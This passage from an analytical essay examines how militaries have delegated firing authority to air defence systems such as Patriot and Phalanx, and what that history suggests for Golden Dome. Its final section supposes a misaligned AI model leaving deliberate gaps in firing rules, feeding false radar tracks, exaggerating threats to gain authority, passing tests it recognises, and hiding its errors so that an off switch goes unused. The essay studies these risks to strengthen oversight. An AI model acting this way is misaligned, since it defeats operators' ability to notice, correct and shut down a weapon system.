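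Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command is also compatible with the sceptics' view. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, which a military can do while still requiring a person to approve each attack.

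But forty years of restraint is weaker evidence than it sounds that militaries would choose to hold back. For most of that time, computers could not reliably recognise a tank in a wood or tell a soldier from a farmer, so even a military eager to delegate would have held back. Militaries' willingness to hold back has been tested only since such recognition became plausible.

Secrecy makes even those years hard to judge, because the Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop in 2023 which autonomous systems, if any, it had approved. Just Security also points out that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Automatic fire has already extended beyond defence with Harpy, but only against one kind of target, radars, so the sceptics are right about general authority.

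The conditions argument describes current practice better than the speed argument does. It is less reliable as a forecast, because a military could relax the conditions one at a time without any single step amounting to general offensive authority. It might drop the requirement of a defensive purpose for targets as distinctive as radars, allow a networked interceptor a wider area, and then accept learned software because fixed rules cannot handle so much data.

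### Four predictions

The precedents support four more specific predictions, with varying strength.

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Authority grows fastest under saturation attack | Forces under the heaviest attacks keep per-shot approval, while less threatened forces extend automatic fire |
| Accidents narrow authority without ending the system | After an accident, a military abandons the weapon or lets it fire more freely at the same kind of target |
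| Nominal approval weakens before formal authority changes | Operators catch planted errors as often as ever until the day their military authorises automatic fire |
| Militaries reuse a mode built for one threat against another | New threats lead to new modes with their own reviews, while the old modes keep to their original targets |

#### Saturation attacks

Patriot provides mixed evidence that saturation leads militaries to use automatic fire. The Scud attacks of 1991 helped persuade the Army to make automatic fire the default by 2002, but batteries also switched from automatic to manual fire at some point during the 1991 war. In 2003 crews used automatic mode because the Army expected heavy missile attacks, but only nine came. Fear of saturation may therefore influence the decision to use automatic fire more than actual saturation does.

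Cost can also discourage delegation. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that American warships in the Red Sea used interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as the drones they destroyed. If a ship carries 60 missiles and automatically fires two at each drone, 30 cheap drones will use up its supply. A captain facing a large attack may want to let the guns fire automatically but keep personal control over the missiles.

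The 2026 war with Iran should be a good test of the prediction because Iran's attacks were so large. If the Army's next air defence manual extends automatic mode to drones or cruise missiles, the prediction will look much stronger. If it still requires manual approval for both, the speed argument will have failed where it should be strongest.

#### What follows an accident

The prediction about accidents has the best support. After 2003 the Air Force took away the batteries' authority, and the Army later restricted automatic mode but kept Patriot. Bode and Watts find the same pattern more generally, with some changes in tactics but no fundamental reassessment of whether to keep adding automation.

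The prediction leaves out failures to fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant use Langley and Tower 22 to argue that Golden Dome needs decision rules written before an attack. Hegseth's phrase "risk of inaction" reflects a similar concern. A military that reacts to each failure may reduce a machine's authority after it shoots down a friendly aircraft and expand its authority after a drone gets through. If drones get through more often than friendly aircraft are shot down, the machine's authority will tend to grow.

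Narrowing a system's authority may also be harder when its software is learned. After 2003 the Army could simply require crews to engage aircraft manually. But if a learned classifier makes a mistake because of an unusual combination of haze, speed and paint, nobody may know which cases to exclude. The choice is then closer to one between keeping the whole automatic mode and abandoning it.

#### Approval that becomes a formality

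In 2003, Patriot crews approved mistaken shots, which shows that human approval can become a formality. But the Army had already made automatic fire the default, so the case does not show that approval weakens before the formal rules change.

Targeting software could provide a better test. An officer who receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, and one who receives 4,000 has about seven. At the higher volume, the Pentagon could still truthfully say that a human had approved every target.

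The Pentagon could not tell from approval rates alone whether officers were judging each recommendation, because they should approve more of them as the machine improves. It would need to plant recommendations it knows to be wrong and record how many the officers reject. If they reject 90% at the lower workload and 40% at the higher one, human approval has become a weaker check even though the formal rules have not changed.

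#### Old modes, new targets

There is good evidence that militaries reuse the hardware and logic of automatic fire. Patriot inherited logic from Safeguard, and the Phalanx gun and its control system went into C-RAM and SeaRAM. In an important exception, the Navy reused the Phalanx gun against small boats but gave an operator control over the shot. Militaries can therefore reuse an automatic weapon without letting it fire on its own authority.

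Golden Dome may repeat Patriot's history. Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that its contracts have so far paid for sensors, interceptors and launches, but not for the rule that turns sensor data into a decision to fire. They support the programme and want more work on such rules, so they are not impartial. But if officials leave the rule until late, engineers will have a strong reason to adapt an existing one, as Patriot's designers did.

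The September counter-drone policy also directs officials to use relevant earlier approvals when they make comparable decisions. This saves time when the cases are alike, but officials may see the same gun and software and overlook a change in what else is flying nearby.

### What misaligned AI would change

A fixed-rule interceptor battery has no aims, so it cannot be misaligned. It can also fire only at things in range, and only until its magazine is empty. Putting a misaligned model in charge of one Phalanx gun would be reckless, but the gun would still cover only a few kilometres.

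The greater danger comes from whoever or whatever writes the firing rules, supplies the tracks or turns on automatic mode. On the classic systems, people and simple software do these jobs. Someone who controlled even one of these jobs could misuse many batteries at once, even if every battery worked as designed.

#### Writing the rules

A misaligned AI model drafting a fleet's doctrine statements could leave a small gap in a defensive rule, such as a height band or direction in which the rule does not cover missiles. An officer might miss such a gap more easily than a rule that fires at friendly aircraft. Gaps like this also occur by accident, so finding one would not prove that the model left it deliberately.

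This is the easiest of the three jobs to check if the model's output is a fixed rule. A simple program can test all 4,096 combinations of a rule with 12 yes-or-no conditions. The crew can also run the rule on real tracks with firing disabled, as Aegis crews can. These checks work the same way whether a sailor or a model wrote the rule, but they no longer work if the military replaces the written rule with the model itself.

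#### Supplying the tracks

A model that supplies the tracks could do more harm with less chance of detection. The batteries near Karbala behaved as designed when they fired at a missile that did not exist. In a shared system such as Golden Dome, one model might combine the data for Patriot, Aegis and other weapons. If that model produced a false track, every crew would see it, and a crew that checked with another unit would be told the track was real.

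Unlike a second copy of the model, which would have the same flaws, a radar with its own simple software would help even if it were less accurate overall.

Testing gives less reassurance for a learned model than for written rules. If a system makes no errors in 10,000 trials, testers can usually be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble combat. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, warns that battlefields always vary more than the data used to build and verify a system. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A misaligned model that could recognise a test might pass all 10,000 trials and still be unsafe.

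#### Turning on automatic mode

In Guetlein's description of Golden Dome, operators control the level of automation. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that a threat has grown enough to justify more automation, and what happens when an enemy learns what triggers the change. If operators increase automation because of a model's threat estimate, the model's output in effect helps determine how much authority the model gets. A model could therefore gain authority by exaggerating a threat, whether because it is misaligned or because of an ordinary fault.

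Designers could reduce this risk by basing the decision on sensors and people that the model does not control. Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing and rehearsing the rules in advance, and cite Israel's automatic missile warnings as an example. Advance rules are sensible, but the comparison is limited because a false warning only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false shot may bring down an aircraft or start a war.

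These three jobs bear on two of the conditions that Bode and Watts set for meaningful human control. Operators must understand how the system makes its decisions, which is difficult with a learned model, and they must understand the situation around them, which is difficult if the same model supplies their picture of it. The CSIS proposal to treat the software behind the whole kill chain as a weapon would at least bring these jobs under weapons policy. Otherwise the Pentagon might examine the launcher much more closely than the model that supplies its targets.

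#### Why an off switch may not be enough

For an off switch to prevent harm, someone has to notice the problem, decide to act in time and find that the switch works:

chance of stopping it = chance of noticing × chance of acting in time × chance that the switch works

If the three figures are 90%, 90% and 99%, people stop the system about 80% of the time. With a fixed-rule battery, none of the figures depends on the battery's objective, and engineers can improve each one separately.

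A strategic system, one that anticipates how people will respond and acts accordingly, could lower each of the three chances. If it supplies the displays that people rely on, it could hide its errors and reduce the chance of noticing from 90% to 10%, which would cut the total to about 9%. It could also behave well until a crisis, when officers would be most reluctant to switch it off. The history of air defence contains no such system, so evidence about how likely one is has to come from tests of AI models themselves.

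An off switch can become unusable even if the machine does nothing to prevent its use. If a country relied on Golden Dome during a nuclear attack, switching it off would mean giving up the country's defence. Restricting Patriot in 2003 posed a much less serious version of this problem.

People may also be unprepared to take over. Kahn and colleagues' CSET study of Aegis and Patriot describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft. Critics argued that reliance on automation had weakened pilots' skills. An air defence crew that had rarely chosen targets by hand could likewise lack the skills to take over during an attack.

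American policy also limits who may use the switch. The June 2026 presidential memorandum bars AI suppliers from disabling models that the military has deployed unless they have approval (Constantin, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, 2026). It also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). There is a good argument for the ban on disabling models, since a supplier's switch could let a company, or a hacker who broke into it, disarm a defence under attack.

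But the supplier may be the first to learn that its model is unsafe. Before the 2003 invasion, a Raytheon employee warned Patriot soldiers not to shoot. The government could keep sole control of the switch and still require suppliers to report dangerous faults at once to an officer with the authority to use it. That officer would also need a fallback, such as a fixed-rule mode that crews had practised using with the AI turned off.
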